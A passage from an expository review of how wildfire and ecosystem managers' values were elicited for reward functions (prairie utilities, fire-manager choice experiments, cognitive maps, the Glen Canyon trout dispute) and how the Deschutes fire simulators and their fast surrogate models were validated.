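| Good to poor | Burn and graze | 0 (fixed) | 0 | 0 (fixed) |

The seven biologists had the same employer, similar training and an objective they had already agreed on. They broadly agreed on how to score successful outcomes but differed widely on failures. A poor prairie that stays poor after a year of burning and grazing scored anywhere from 5 to 60, and one biologist ranked it below losing a good prairie after spending nothing. Four preferred keeping a good prairie for free to restoring a poor one at full cost, and the other three preferred the restoration.

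Gannon and colleagues used the medians from the rating exercise to set the extreme cases for rest and for combined burning and grazing, then used the curve to fill in the cases where cover stays in the same band. For example, the curve gives the middle of the 45–60 percent band 63.75 points out of 100. For a site that stays in that band under rest, the team therefore went 63.75 percent of the way from 40 (stays poor) to 95 (stays good), which gives about 75, or a utility of 0.75. For the treatments in between, they used a cost scale from 1 to 10, with no dollar figures, on which staff at a 2009 meeting had put rest at 1, grazing at 5, burning at 8 and the combination at 10.

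Part of the resulting table follows. In each cell the first number is the utility under rest and the second is the utility after burning and grazing.

| Cover this year | Next year 60–100% | Next year 45–60% | Next year 30–45% | Next year 0–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–100% | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.61 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| 45–60% | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.33 | 0.29 / 0.12 |
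| 30–45% | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.42 | 0.37 / 0.17 |
| 0–30% | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.25 |

Suppose a site has 50 percent native cover and would certainly stay in its band if left alone, for a utility of 0.75. Burning and grazing yields 0.83 if the site moves up a band and 0.61 if it stays. Over one year, the treatment is worth doing if its chance of success is above about 64 percent, because (0.75 − 0.61) / (0.83 − 0.61) is 0.64. The required chance is lower over a longer period because a better prairie continues to provide higher utility in later years.

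The table scores improvement as well as condition. Moving from the bottom band to the top scores 0.97, while staying in the top band scores 0.92. A large enough bonus for improvement could lead an optimizer to let a prairie decline and then restore it, but this one is too small. Two years in the top band under rest score 1.84, while slipping one band and recovering scores 1.56. Losses also count for more than gains, and the gap widens with the cost of the treatment. Gannon and colleagues take the widening gap to mean that staff feel worse about losing native plants when they have paid to keep them.

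The team's calculations introduced some values that nobody had stated. The median score for losing a good prairie under rest was 10 out of 100, but it became 0.18 in the table because the team rescaled the extremes to fit the curve. The team also set the discount factor without using the exercises. It chose 0.993 a year, partly so that the computation would settle on a stable policy. With that factor, utility a century from now counts about half as much as utility today. Houtman and colleagues used a much higher discount rate for wildfire, 4 percent a year.

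All 25 people at the 2008 workshop worked for the Fish and Wildlife Service. As far as Gannon and colleagues report, the staff set the objective without input from ranchers whose cattle might do the grazing, duck hunters, neighbours who would breathe the smoke, or tribes. The Service owns the land and is legally responsible for it, so its staff had a fair claim to choose. But their consensus shows only that people within one agency could agree, which is much easier than getting a timber company and a wildlife biologist to agree about the Deschutes.

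### What fire managers expect to do and what they would prefer

Calkin, Venn and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating US federal wildland fire managers' preferences toward competing strategic suppression objectives*, used a choice experiment, which infers people's values from their choices. In March 2009 they emailed 2,054 federal fire managers, and 583 (28 percent) completed the survey. About 85 percent of respondents worked for the Forest Service, and 38 percent were agency administrators, such as district rangers, who set the strategy for a fire.

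Each manager saw three maps of hypothetical fires in extreme weather, with homes and a valuable watershed in the fire's possible path. Either five or thirty homes, worth $200,000 each on average, were at risk, and an unsuppressed fire had a 25 or 75 percent chance of reaching them. For each map, the manager chose four times among three strategies. The strategies differed in what crews would protect, the chance of success, the hours flown, the days worked on the fire line, how long the fire would last, and the cost, which ranged from $0.2 million to $15 million.

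The managers gave two answers each time. The "expected" answer was the strategy that best met the expectations of the community, agency leaders, and politicians and followed federal policy. The "preferred" answer was the one they believed would give the best long-term results if they ignored those expectations.

To turn choices into values, Calkin and colleagues assumed that each strategy has a utility V, a weighted sum of its features, and that managers choose strategies with a higher V more often:

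$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}, \qquad V_i = \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots$$

Here P(i) is the probability of choosing strategy i, the x's are its features and the β's are their weights. A computer finds the weights that best fit the recorded choices. Dividing one weight by another gives the rate at which managers trade one feature for the other.

| Feature of the strategy | Weight in expected choices | Weight in preferred choices |
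|---|---|---|
| $1 million more of homes saved, on average | +0.88 | +0.40 |
| Watershed certain to escape severe fire | +1.23 | +0.57 |
| One more day of fire | −0.026 | −0.007 |
| $1 million more of spending | +0.086 | −0.104 |

In their preferred choices, managers would spend about $3.9 million of public money to save $1 million worth of homes (0.404 divided by 0.104). They would spend $5.4 million to keep severe fire out of the watershed and $70,000 to shorten the fire by a day. The estimate for keeping moderate fire out of the watershed was about $350,000, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Spending nearly four times the market value of the homes is hard to reconcile with a policy that spending should match the values at risk, even though a home can be worth more than its market price to the people who live in it.

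The expected choices have no such exchange rate, because the weight on cost is positive. With everything else equal, managers expected to choose the more expensive strategy. Calkin and colleagues suggest that a manager who has spent heavily can more easily defend a fire that escapes, although they think the $15 million ceiling may have been too low to make anyone worry about cost. A modeller who used these weights as a reward function would reward the optimizer for spending more, even when the extra money improved nothing else.

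The two answers also differed on letting fires burn. In the few choices that offered monitoring without suppression, managers preferred it 34 percent of the time but expected to use it only 6 percent of the time. The survey can't show which answer is the better guide to policy. The preferred answers are closer to what managers believe is good for the land, but they are officials' private judgments, and they varied so much that the fitted weights explained them far less well than the expected answers.

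Danger to crews carried little weight in either set of answers, even though federal policy puts human life first. Managers expected to choose strategies with slightly more days on the fire line, other things being equal. This may be because the survey described danger as hours flown and days worked, and managers may believe that good safety practice prevents deaths however long crews are exposed. In a Canadian study that Calkin and colleagues cite, fire experts were shown "potential for loss of life" as an explicit item, which included residents as well as crews, and it mattered most to them. People with the same values can evidently produce very different weights depending on how a researcher measures danger.

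Wibbenmeyer, Hand and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Preferences in Strategic Wildfire Decision Making*, used the expected answers from the same survey to test how managers respond to probability. A manager who wanted to minimize average losses would treat a 75 percent chance of fire reaching the homes as three times as serious as a 25 percent chance. To measure departures from this, they fitted a curve that converts a stated probability p into the weight it seems to carry in decisions:

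$$\pi(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

If γ is 1, people take probabilities at face value. For the chance of fire reaching homes, γ was estimated at 0.20. At that value, a 25 percent chance gets a weight of 0.34 and a 75 percent chance gets 0.46, so tripling the probability raises its weight by only about a third. The number of homes had a similarly weak effect, with thirty homes counting about 1.3 times as much as five, rather than six times.

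Judged by average losses, managers reacted too strongly to small threats relative to large ones. Wibbenmeyer and colleagues conclude that managers could get more from their crews and money by committing less to low-risk fires. Their evidence comes from the minority of managers who replied, and they were judging hypothetical fires. Some of the results are also odd, such as an apparent preference for strategies with a 50 percent chance of saving the watershed.

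Experts' choices reflect misjudged probabilities and career incentives as well as values, so a statistical model that learns a reward function from those choices needs extra assumptions to separate the three. Wibbenmeyer and colleagues also say they do not know whether the managers' choices reflect what the wider public wants.

### Relative importance in federal risk assessments

Federal wildfire risk assessments ask officials for weights directly. Analysts first map the resources and assets that fire could affect, such as homes, drinking water and wildlife habitat. Specialists then estimate how much of its value each one would lose or gain at different fire intensities. Finally, senior land managers give the most important resource a score of 100 and score the others relative to it. For each cell of the map, the expected change in value is:

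$$\text{E(change)} = \sum_j w_j \sum_i p_i \, r_{ij}$$

In this formula, p_i is the yearly chance of a fire of intensity i, r_ij is the share of its value that resource j gains or loses in such a fire, and w_j is the weight of resource j in that cell. The procedure separates facts from values by taking r from specialists, p from fire models, and the scores behind w from officials.

Officials score each resource as a whole, and analysts then spread its share of the total over the map cells it occupies. In a hypothetical example, officials give homes 100, drinking water 60 and habitat 40, so their shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent. If homes occupy 1,000 cells and habitat occupies 20,000, each cell of homes carries 0.05 percent of the total and each cell of habitat 0.001 percent, so one cell of homes counts as much as 50 cells of habitat. If biologists then map another 20,000 cells of habitat,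 one cell of homes counts as much as 100, even though the officials' scores have not changed. An official who wants a particular trade-off between homes and habitat therefore has to check the weights per cell as well as the scores.

In an earlier exercise, Rideout and others (2008) had fire managers compare protected resources in pairs and then agree on a single set of values. Calkin and colleagues object that the managers' answers mixed how much they valued a resource with how easily they thought fire would damage it, that seeking consensus can hide real differences between managers, and that the exercise left out the benefits of fire. The risk assessments address the first and third objections by asking specialists about damage and benefit separately. But if officials agree on one set of scores, their differences still disappear from the calculation.

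### Maps of cause and effect

Weights cannot explain why two people who both care about wildlife disagree over a planned burn. *Cognitive Maps Reveal Diverse Perceptions of How Prescribed Fire Affects Forests* (2020) examines the reasons for such disagreements. Between November 2017 and March 2018, researchers met 111 people in the Eastern Cascades of central Oregon, a region that includes part of Deschutes County. The researchers had selected them at random, by area and affiliation, from a list of 787 people involved in wildfire management. Each person drew a diagram of the factors that affect wildfire risk, with arrows showing which factors increase or decrease others. The diagrams had between 9 and 48 factors each.

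The researchers followed every chain of arrows from prescribed fire (fire that managers light on purpose) to something people value, and multiplied the signs. For example, one person might draw a chain in which burning reduces bitterbrush, a shrub that provides habitat for mule deer. That chain has one minus and one plus, so burning harms deer habitat. Another person might draw a chain in which burning reduces the fuel for a severe fire that would destroy the same habitat. That chain has two minuses, so burning helps. The two people could give deer the same weight and still want different policies, and evidence about bitterbrush and severe fire might reduce their disagreement.

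A chain was about 17 times as likely to show prescribed fire helping as harming, after adjusting for its length and other factors. People saw the most harm to air quality, wildlife and scenery, and the most benefit to cultural and historical values, native plants, water quality and firefighter safety. Private citizens and businesses emphasized harm more than fire crews and non-governmental organizations did.

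When the researchers merged individual maps into group maps of up to 32 people, the share of helpful chains fell. They interpret this as a loss of consensus in larger groups, which may be right. But merging also joins one person's arrows to another's, creating chains that neither drew. Longer chains multiply more signs, which tends to push the share towards half whatever people believe. The researchers did not test whether the effect of group size was statistically significant.

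Jetter, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Scenarios for fire-adapted communities*, held six workshops in Ashland, Oregon, where groups of three to eight people drew their maps together. The groups agreed that fire is ecologically important but disagreed about a basic fact, the effect of more prescribed fire on overall risk. City and business leaders and a group of state and Bureau of Land Management fire managers expected it to increase the risk, while Forest Service managers expected it to reduce the risk. None of these groups was very confident, so better evidence might change their minds. The conservationists' maps were almost entirely about ecosystems and included no social or economic costs, whereas the city leaders included smoke, public health and lost tourism.

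The Nature Conservancy, a conservation group that wants fire used more in the area, invited the participants partly because they had supported earlier initiatives. Strong opponents of burning may therefore have been missing. The groups also left out some individual ideas when each drew a single map. One participant had suggested in a questionnaire that local health care providers could help vulnerable people cope with smoke, but the group's map did not include this idea.

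A cognitive map shows what people think is at stake and how they think the landscape works, but not how much of one thing they would give up for another. The researchers in central Oregon deliberately did not ask people to state their values. People building an optimizer could use such maps to choose reward components or find disputed facts to test in a simulator, but someone would still have to supply the weights for those components.

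Another approach is to ask people which actions they want. In *Would You Like Fires with That* (2017), residents of eastern Oregon marked on maps where they wanted thinning or burning, and researchers ran the results through a model of fire spread. Marking a map is easier than answering a question about weights. But marking a hillside for thinning may reflect a belief about fire, a preference for open forest or a wish to protect a particular house, and the mark alone does not show which.

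### When the objection is to the action

Some people care about an action itself, not only its results. This became a practical problem below Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, where introduced rainbow and brown trout threaten the humpback chub, an endangered native fish. Crews removed trout near the mouth of the Little Colorado River from 2003 to 2006. Runge, Bean and colleagues (2011), in *Non-Native Fish Control below Glen Canyon Dam*, report that this controlled the trout and that adult chub increased over the same years, although scientists dispute whether the removal caused the increase.

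Several Native American tribes objected to killing thousands of fish in a place that is sacred to them and fundamental to their religious beliefs and ceremonies. Neither a larger chub population nor better evidence that removal works would resolve this objection. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, cancelled the removal planned for 2010 and began assessing other methods.

As part of that assessment, agencies and tribes met for two workshops in Mesa, Arizona, in October and November 2010. At the first, they listed their goals, including cultural ones, and combined control methods into options. Four teams then spent two weeks estimating how each option would perform on each goal. At the second workshop, the participants set their weights by swing weighting, in which people judge how much it matters to move each goal from its worst to its best level among the options. Asking only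 how "important" a goal is would miss how much the options differ on it. Someone may think hydropower matters enormously and still give it a low weight because all the options produce nearly the same amount. Runge and colleagues deliberately kept each agency's and tribe's values separate and scored the options once for each participant.

Options that removed trout between the Paria River and Badger Rapid ranked at or near the top for every agency and tribe. That stretch is more than 50 miles upstream of the disputed site, and removing trout there was an idea from the workshops that neither side had been arguing over in the original dispute. These options did better than removal at the Little Colorado alone, both for cultural reasons and because they gave the chub a better chance. They also did better than changing water releases from the dam, mainly because of the effects on sport fishing,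 wilderness recreation and cultural goals.

The tribes' high scores do not show that they consented to the killing. A ranking shows only which of the listed options does best, and the leading options still allowed removal at the Little Colorado as a backup if the upstream work was not enough. Runge and colleagues describe their analysis as a simplified picture of the decision and a starting point for the consultations leading to it.

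A modeller could include the tribes' objection in an MDP in two main ways. One is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time crews kill fish at the site. This is possible because the reward can depend on the action as well as on the resulting landscape, and the prairie utility already penalizes burning this way. But a large enough gain in chub would then outweigh the penalty and justify the killing. The other way is to remove the action from the list of options, so that no gain can justify it. This is closer to how people usually treat something sacred, but it also rules the action out if the chub are about to disappear. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the tribes object to killing fish at all, to killing them in that place, or to killing them without a good enough reason, and a score for trout and chub numbers doesn't include this information.

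A later analysis for the dam's long-term plan had the same difficulty. In *Decision analysis to support development of the Glen Canyon Dam*, Runge and LaGory (2015) caution that their results cover only goals they could find a numerical measure for. Some invited stakeholders chose not to take part, and Runge and LaGory advise the agencies to consider other input as well.

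## Whether the fire simulators can be trusted

Even if every constituency accepted the same reward function, it would be applied only to simulated forests. Before acting on a policy computed for the Deschutes, a manager would want to know whether the fast surrogate model used in the optimization reproduces the slower simulator it approximates, whether that simulator reproduces real fires, and whether it would still do so under a policy nobody has tried. In their two 2017 papers, McGregor and colleagues tested only how well the surrogate matches the simulator. Evidence on real fires comes mostly from related models, and there is very little evidence on untried policies.

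### The chain of models

Houtman and colleagues built the simulator by linking existing models. For each simulated year, it uses the weather from one of the 25 whole seasons recorded by a station at nearby Cabin Lake between 1985 and 2009. It takes the number and dates of ignitions from the forest's records for the same years, and places ignitions more often where fires have started before. FARSITE, a fire-spread program, then simulates how each fire spreads across 30-metre pixels, based on the slope, the fuel and the changing wind.

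A separate model determines how long the fire lasts. If crews are fighting it, their chance of containing it on a given day depends on the type of fuel, whether it is spreading quickly that day, and how many bursts of fast spread it has already had. Finney, Grenfell and McHugh (2009), in *Modeling containment of large wildfires using generalized linear mixed-model analysis*, fitted the formula for this chance to 306 fires and tested it against independent data. If nobody is fighting the fire, it burns until a day of mild, damp weather or until 31 October, when the simulated season ends.

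The program then updates the vegetation. The Forest Vegetation Simulator (FVS), which models the growth of individual trees, would be too slow to run for every pixel, so the team used it beforehand to build a table. For each type of stand, the table gives the type it becomes after undisturbed growth, a surface fire or a crown fire. A formula estimates what the crews spent, and in the 2017 version a scheduler picks the pixels to log.

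| Link | Built from | Checked against data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignitions | Forest records, 1985–2009 | Average fire danger at ignition matches history | 2 percent of suppressed fires escape the first crews, always in severe weather |
| Weather | 25 seasons at one station | Same comparison | The next 100 years repeat those seasons |
| Spread (FARSITE) | Maps of fuel, trees and terrain | No comparison with past Deschutes fires reported | FARSITE's equations hold in this forest |
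| Duration | 306 fires, 2001–2005 | Containment formula tested on independent data | Unsuppressed fires burn until mild weather or 31 October |
| Regrowth (FVS) | Forest inventory plots | None reported | Burnt ground cannot burn again for 20 to 50 years |
| Suppression cost | Records of past fires | Formula fitted to reported costs | The formula still holds as the forest changes |
| Harvest | Existing forest practice rules | None reported | The rules stay the same |

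Houtman and colleagues report only one check of their own simulator against history, the comparison in the first two rows, which uses two standard indices of fire danger. The energy release component (ERC) measures how much heat the fuel could give off, given how dry it is, and the spread component measures how fast a fire could move. The simulated averages of both were within one percentage point of the historical averages. This shows that the sampling works, but the simulated weather is copied from the historical weather, so the averages could hardly have differed much.

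Each simulated year reuses the weather from one of 25 past seasons, drawn at random with equal probability. The weather can therefore never be worse than in the worst of those seasons, which comes up about four times a century. Droughts that last several years occur only when dry seasons happen to be drawn in a row. Houtman and colleagues themselves cite projections that the weather behind the largest and most expensive fires will become more common.

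The regrowth assumption directly affects the case for letting fires burn. The team assumed that burnt ponderosa pine cannot burn again for 20 years, mixed conifer for 30, mountain hemlock for 40 and lodgepole pine for 50. They took these figures from published intervals between fires and from expert opinion. If ponderosa stands become flammable again after ten years, the simulator exaggerates the savings. Comparing each future with and without the first fire does not remove this error, because the error matters most on land that the first fire burned.

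### Building a fast substitute

A 100-year simulation took up to 20 minutes in 2013 and up to seven hours in 2017. Much of the difference probably comes from the policies being simulated. When crews fight every fire, FARSITE has to simulate the spread of only the 2 percent that escape, or about 30 fires per century at 15 ignitions a year. A policy that lets most fires burn could require it to simulate hundreds. The optimizer scores each candidate policy on 30 trajectories, which could take 210 hours of computing at seven hours each.

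*Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by reusing old simulations. It builds on Model-Free Monte Carlo (MFMC), which Fonteneau and others published in 2010. MFMC keeps a database of single steps from earlier runs, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The program uses these steps to build a history for a new policy without simulating any fires. It finds the recorded step most similar to the current state and the policy's chosen action, takes that step's reward and next state, and repeats.

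The method breaks down when the state has many features, because no recorded step is then similar in all of them. A step might have the right forest but the wrong wind, or the right wind but a fire that started somewhere else. McGregor and colleagues dealt with this by leaving weather and ignition location out of the comparison. They call the result MFMC with independencies, or MFMCi. It relies on splitting the state into the landscape x and the weather and ignition w:

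$$\Pr(x', w' \mid x, w, a) = \Pr(w')\,\Pr(x' \mid x, w, a)$$

Here a is the action and a prime marks the next step. The equation means that the next landscape depends on the present landscape, the weather and the action, but the next weather depends on none of them. The program can therefore use whatever weather comes with the best-matching landscape. This independence holds exactly inside the simulator, which draws its weather at random, but only roughly outdoors, where dry years can cluster.

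To fill the database, the team ran one 100-year trajectory for each of 360 "seed" policies, which decide whether to suppress a fire from the ERC and the date. At up to seven hours each, this is as much as 2,520 hours of computing, but it has to be done only once. The program compares landscapes on seven summary features:

- canopy closure, height, base height and bulk density
- the density of the stands
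- the number of pixels with heavy fuel
- a measure of stand volume and age

It puts all seven numbers on a common scale with equal weights, and it weights the year so heavily that a step from year 40 can only match another step from year 40. These seven numbers replace the roughly 13 million that describe the full map.

### Stitching two years together

An invented example shows the procedure with a single landscape feature, the share of pixels with heavy fuel. The new policy suppresses a fire if the ERC is 60 or more and otherwise lets it burn. The database has two recorded steps for each year:

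| Year | Step | Heavy fuel | ERC | Result if suppressed | Result if left to burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 28% | 40 | 30%, costs $0.1 million | 24%, no cost |
| 1 | B | 35% | 80 | 37%, costs $2 million | 20%, no cost |
| 2 | C | 25% | 85 | 27%, costs $1.5 million | 12%, no cost |
| 2 | D | 33% | 30 | 34%, costs $0.1 million | 31%, no cost |

The forest starts with 29 percent heavy fuel. In year 1 the closest landscape is A, so the program uses A's weather. The ERC of 40 is below 60, so the policy lets the fire burn, and heavy fuel falls to 24 percent at no cost. In year 2 the closest landscape is C, which has an ERC of 85. The policy suppresses the fire, heavy fuel ends at 27 percent, and the two years cost $1.5 million. The program then sets A and C aside so that no other trajectory for the same policy can use them.

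This works because the database holds the results of both actions. An ordinary run would record only the result of the action the seed policy chose. If the seed policy had let the fire in C burn, there would be no result for suppressing it, and the program would have to find a step where the seed policy and the new policy agreed. That could be D, if the seed policy had let that fire burn too. The forest would then jump from 24 to 33 percent heavy fuel, and a dangerous season would become a mild one. Over a century, such jumps would bias the weather towards seasons in which the two policies agree. McGregor and colleagues therefore had the slow simulator compute the results of both actions at every step while filling the database, and continued the trajectory with the action the seed policy chose.

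They also proved a limit on how far the estimated value of a policy can be from its true value in the simulator:

$$\left|\hat V_\pi - V_\pi\right| \le C\,\alpha, \qquad C = L_R \sum_{b=0}^{h-1} \sum_{j=0}^{h-b-1} L_f^{\,j}$$

The distance α measures how far away a match may be, L_R how strongly a difference between landscapes can affect the reward, L_f how much that difference can grow in one step, and h the number of steps. The bound soon becomes too loose to use. Over 100 steps, the double sum is 5,050 if differences never grow, but about 1.5 million if they can grow by 10 percent a step. The proof also requires a policy that changes smoothly, but a rule such as "suppress at 60 or above" changes abruptly. The original version of the proof assumes that the database covers every possible state, which is reportedly impossible for this forest. Confidence in the surrogate therefore has to come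 from experiments.

### How well the surrogate matched

The stakeholders were meant to explore policies through fan charts, which show how the spread of simulated outcomes changes from year to year. McGregor and colleagues measured how far the surrogate moved the middle line of each chart, the median. Their visual fidelity error is:

$$\sum_{v}\sum_{t=0}^{h} \frac{\text{error}(v,t)}{H_v(\pi)}$$

In this formula, error(v, t) is the gap between the surrogate's median and the slow simulator's median for variable v in year t, and H is the height of that variable's chart. A gap of 5 on a chart 50 units high counts as 0.1, whatever the variable measures. The team added up these scaled gaps for 20 variables covering burned pixels, suppression expenses, timber and ecology.

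They tested one policy of each of three types. For each policy, they treated the medians from 30 runs of the slow simulator as the true medians. Because these medians are noisy, they also resampled the runs to find the smallest error to expect. For a high-error comparison, they drew whole trajectories at random from the database, ignoring the policy.

The intensity policy suppresses fires that start after day 120 of the season with an ERC between 75 and 95. Every method reproduced it well, even the random draws, because the seed policies use the same two variables and many of them make nearly the same decisions.

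The location policy was a harder test because no seed policy does anything like it. It suppresses every fire in the top half of the map and lets every fire in the bottom half burn, as a manager might if one half had houses. Ordinary MFMC did not improve as the database grew, because it could not find similar landscapes with similar fire conditions. MFMCi's error fell quickly. The version without the second action needed more data but caught up at about 40,000 recorded steps.

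The fuel policy lets every fire burn until 30 percent of the landscape has heavy fuel, then suppresses every fire. Fuel builds up so fast that the policy switches permanently within seven years. The biased version had an advantage for this policy because requiring a matching action led it to a trajectory that let fires burn and then to one that suppressed them. The version with both actions could stay on a less suitable trajectory. McGregor and colleagues still recommend recording both actions in general.

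These are good results for a method that ignores where the fuel is, but the error measure can miss serious errors. Rare disasters barely affect a median, but a policy's value is an average that a few huge fires can dominate. Landscape totals can also be accurate when the simulated fuel is in the wrong places. For example, after decades of the location policy, heavy fuel would fill one half of the forest, but the program could match it to a forest with the same amount spread evenly.

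In their paper on optimization, McGregor and colleagues made a second check by running each optimized policy at least 50 times on the slow simulator. The surrogate's value estimates were all too high, as is usual after optimization, but they fell within the middle half of the simulated results. This standard is loose because 50 runs give the average to within roughly a seventh of the spread between individual runs, so an estimate can fall within the middle half and still be clearly wrong about the average. Both checks are also limited to comparing one program with another.

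### Simulated fires and real ones

Even the most sophisticated models of individual wildfires deviate significantly from reality within one to two days, according to Shaddy, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching*. They attribute the errors to the chaotic nature of fire spread, missing physics and poor knowledge of the fuel on the ground. An unsuppressed fire in the Deschutes simulator can burn for much longer than two days.

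Errors in the size of individual fires matter less for choosing a policy than for directing crews, because they may average out over a century if the model makes some fires too big and others too small. They do not average out if the model is always wrong in the same direction, so the more useful tests compare many simulated fires with many real ones.

The best evidence of this kind concerns FSim, which belongs to the same broad family of simulators. FSim simulates hundreds of thousands of fires to estimate the yearly chance of burning across large areas (US Forest Service, *FSim-Wildfire Risk Simulation Project*). In *A generalized wildfire containment algorithm*, Finney, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) tested FSim's firefighting module. They had used daily reports from real fires to build a formula for how much of a fire's edge crews have contained over time, with an adjustable "suppression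 factor". They ran FSim in four regions with nine values of this factor and once without the module, then compared the outlines of simulated and historical fires on six measures of complexity.

The simulated fires had more realistic outlines with the module than without it, but the best suppression factor differed by region, so a modeller needs local data before using the same setting in another forest. The comparison also covered only the shape of the fires, and a simulated fire with a realistic outline can still be in the wrong place or burn at the wrong intensity.

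Carlson, Hawbaker and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a simulation-based wildfire burn probability map for the conterminous US*, tested FSim's predictions of where fires burn. The Forest Service had used FSim to map the yearly chance of burning from 1972–2012 weather, fires up to 2015 and a 2014 fuel map. Carlson and colleagues compared this map with 3,112 fires from 2016 to 2022, after the calibration period. They divided the country into 128 regions and each region into five equal areas, ranked by predicted chance of burning.

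The map predicted where land would burn better than chance. About 70 percent of the burned area fell in its two highest classes, whereas random burning would have put 40 percent there. The expected share was 79 percent. The map was worse at predicting how much of each region would burn, explaining about 30 percent of the variation between western regions and 23 percent between eastern ones.

The predictions were poor in the forested mountains of the West, which include the Cascades. About 1.2 percent of the burnable land there burned each year, about twice the predicted 0.57 percent. Only 28 percent of the burned area was in the class rated most likely to burn, compared with an expected 50 percent. Much of the error came from the largest fires. Across the West, the biggest 1 percent of fires accounted for 27 percent of the burned area. Less than half of the area they burned was in the two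 highest classes, compared with about three quarters for ordinary fires. Huge fires burned ground rated as unlikely to burn in several regions, including the eastern slopes of the Cascades, the kind of country where the Deschutes study site lies.

Carlson and colleagues suspect that the cause is old weather data and old fuel maps. A newer version of the map uses weather from 2006 to 2020 and a 2020 fuel map. They compared both versions with the western fires of 2021 and 2022 and found that 29 percent of the burned area was in the highest class on the old map, compared with 48 percent on the new one. Two fire seasons are not much evidence, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the newer weather data from that of the newer fuel map.

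An earlier study found that many fires in Alberta had burned in places with low predicted probabilities. Parisien and others reasonably objected to tests like these because a few real years cannot represent the thousands of possible years behind a probability map. A place with a 1 percent yearly chance of burning can burn this year without proving the map wrong. Carlson and colleagues accept this objection for single pixels and answer it by adding up results over large regions. They also argue that extreme years such as 2020 are probably a sign of what is coming rather than flukes.

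The Deschutes simulator uses similarly old weather data, so it probably also underestimates future fire. The effect on policy is hard to guess, because worse weather makes it more dangerous to let a fire burn but also makes the next fire more expensive, which increases the benefit of having less fuel.

Carlson and colleagues also did not test FSim's predictions of flame length, a measure of fire intensity, because no suitable data were readily available. They cite critics who say spread models have had too little field testing on crown fires. In the Deschutes, much of the reward depends on whether a fire reaches the tree crowns.

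### Surrogates in 2026

Computing speed is now a much smaller obstacle. *Accelerating Wildfire Hazard Mapping Across Canada with an AI Surrogate Modelling Framework* (Abdelwahed, Olutayo and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on about 22 million fires simulated by BurnP3+, the Canadian counterpart of FSim. For one region in Québec, BurnP3+ took 38.9 hours on 32 processor cores. The network took just under three minutes on four cores, which is about 806 times faster, and 41 seconds with a graphics processor.

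In test regions left out of its training data, the network's ranking of places by burn probability closely matched that of BurnP3+, with a rank correlation of 0.91. On a 13-class hazard scale combining burn probability and intensity, the network and BurnP3+ gave the same class 48 percent of the time and were within one class of each other 87 percent of the time.

Two of their tests changed the fuel, as a management policy would. When they replaced flammable spruce with a less flammable mixed forest, average burn probability fell by 74 percent in the network and 71 percent in BurnP3+. When they replaced the fuel inside simulated fire scars with green aspen, a stand-in for recently burned ground, it fell by 88 percent in the network but only 72 percent in BurnP3+. The remaining burn probability in the network was therefore less than half that in BurnP3+ (12 versus 28 percent of the original).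 This error is worrying for a let-burn study because it exaggerates the protection that an earlier fire provides.

The network was also much less accurate on a separate BurnP3+ study of the Northwest Territories that used different settings. Its average error in burn probability rose from 0.35 in the national test to 4.6 on the same scale, and almost all of the error was overestimation. Fifteen minutes of further training on one scenario from the new study reduced the error on three others to about 0.3. Retraining is quick, but someone first has to run the slow simulator and notice the mismatch.

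Abdelwahed and colleagues state that their network inherits the limitations of BurnP3+ because it was trained on fires simulated by BurnP3+. If BurnP3+ underestimates fire in a region, a network that copies it perfectly will too. The network also maps hazard only for a fixed landscape, so a modeller comparing policies over a century would still have to add regrowth and the manager's decisions.

Shaddy and colleagues model single fires instead. They trained their program on 140 simulations from WRF-SFIRE, which models the fire and the air around it together. Given the current burned area, the weather, the terrain and the fuel, the program turns random noise into a plausible map of how the fire will spread over the next three hours, and different noise gives a different map. It can use its own prediction as the starting point for the next three hours. In 12 test cases, its representative prediction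 after 24 simulated hours scored 0.87 for overlap with WRF-SFIRE's burned area, where 1 is a perfect match.

All 152 simulations, including the test cases, began from ignitions that satellites detected in 2023, but the team scored the program against WRF-SFIRE's simulations of those fires, not the areas that actually burned. They also left out fires that grew too large for the simulated area, which might be the most important ones for a policy study.

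### Policies without a track record

The location and fuel tests show that MFMCi can handle policies unlike those in its database, but they used the slow simulator's output as the correct answer. No agency has spent decades letting most fires in the Deschutes burn, so the simulator's predictions for that policy can't be checked against a historical record.

Several parts of the model are based on past fire suppression. Houtman and colleagues took the 2 percent escape rate from a fire researcher's estimate for forests where crews fight the fires. The containment and cost formulas also describe crews working under past policies. If managers let many fires burn, crews might have to watch several long-lasting fires at once and might respond more slowly to a new one, but the model treats the chance of containing one fire as independent of how many others are burning.

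The forest might also respond to fire in ways the regrowth table misses. Houtman and colleagues say the benefit of one fire faded within 25 years partly because they excluded fire's long-term effects on the ecology of burned areas. They suggest that burning may achieve more where the ground has already burned within its natural interval. If so, the simulator undervalues a policy of repeated light fires, though it could instead overvalue that policy if burnt ground becomes flammable sooner than assumed.

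The ideal test, according to Carlson and colleagues, is to start a simulator from an old fuel map and compare its output with a long series of later fires. This would check how well the simulator handles fire spread and weather, but mostly under the suppression policies of the time. Records of fires that managers left alone in wilderness areas could help test what this leaves out, especially the assumption about when unsuppressed fires go out. Those records would need careful handling because managers tend to leave alone the fires that look least dangerous. An agency could also try a new policy on a small scale and correct the model as results came in, but some of the relevant regrowth periods last 50 years.

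## What the optimizer recommended for each group

McGregor and colleagues used the surrogate to search for the best fire policy under each of their four reward functions. Theirs was the first successful search with such a detailed wildfire simulator over a full 100-year horizon. Until then, researchers had used the Deschutes simulator only to compare a few ready-made policies. Three of the four searches produced similar policies that let most fires burn. Only the home owner function led to a policy that suppresses most fires.

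### A policy people can read

Every policy available to the optimizer was a decision tree with the same four questions about a new fire, and the optimizer could change only the thresholds.

| Level | Question | Adjustable thresholds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
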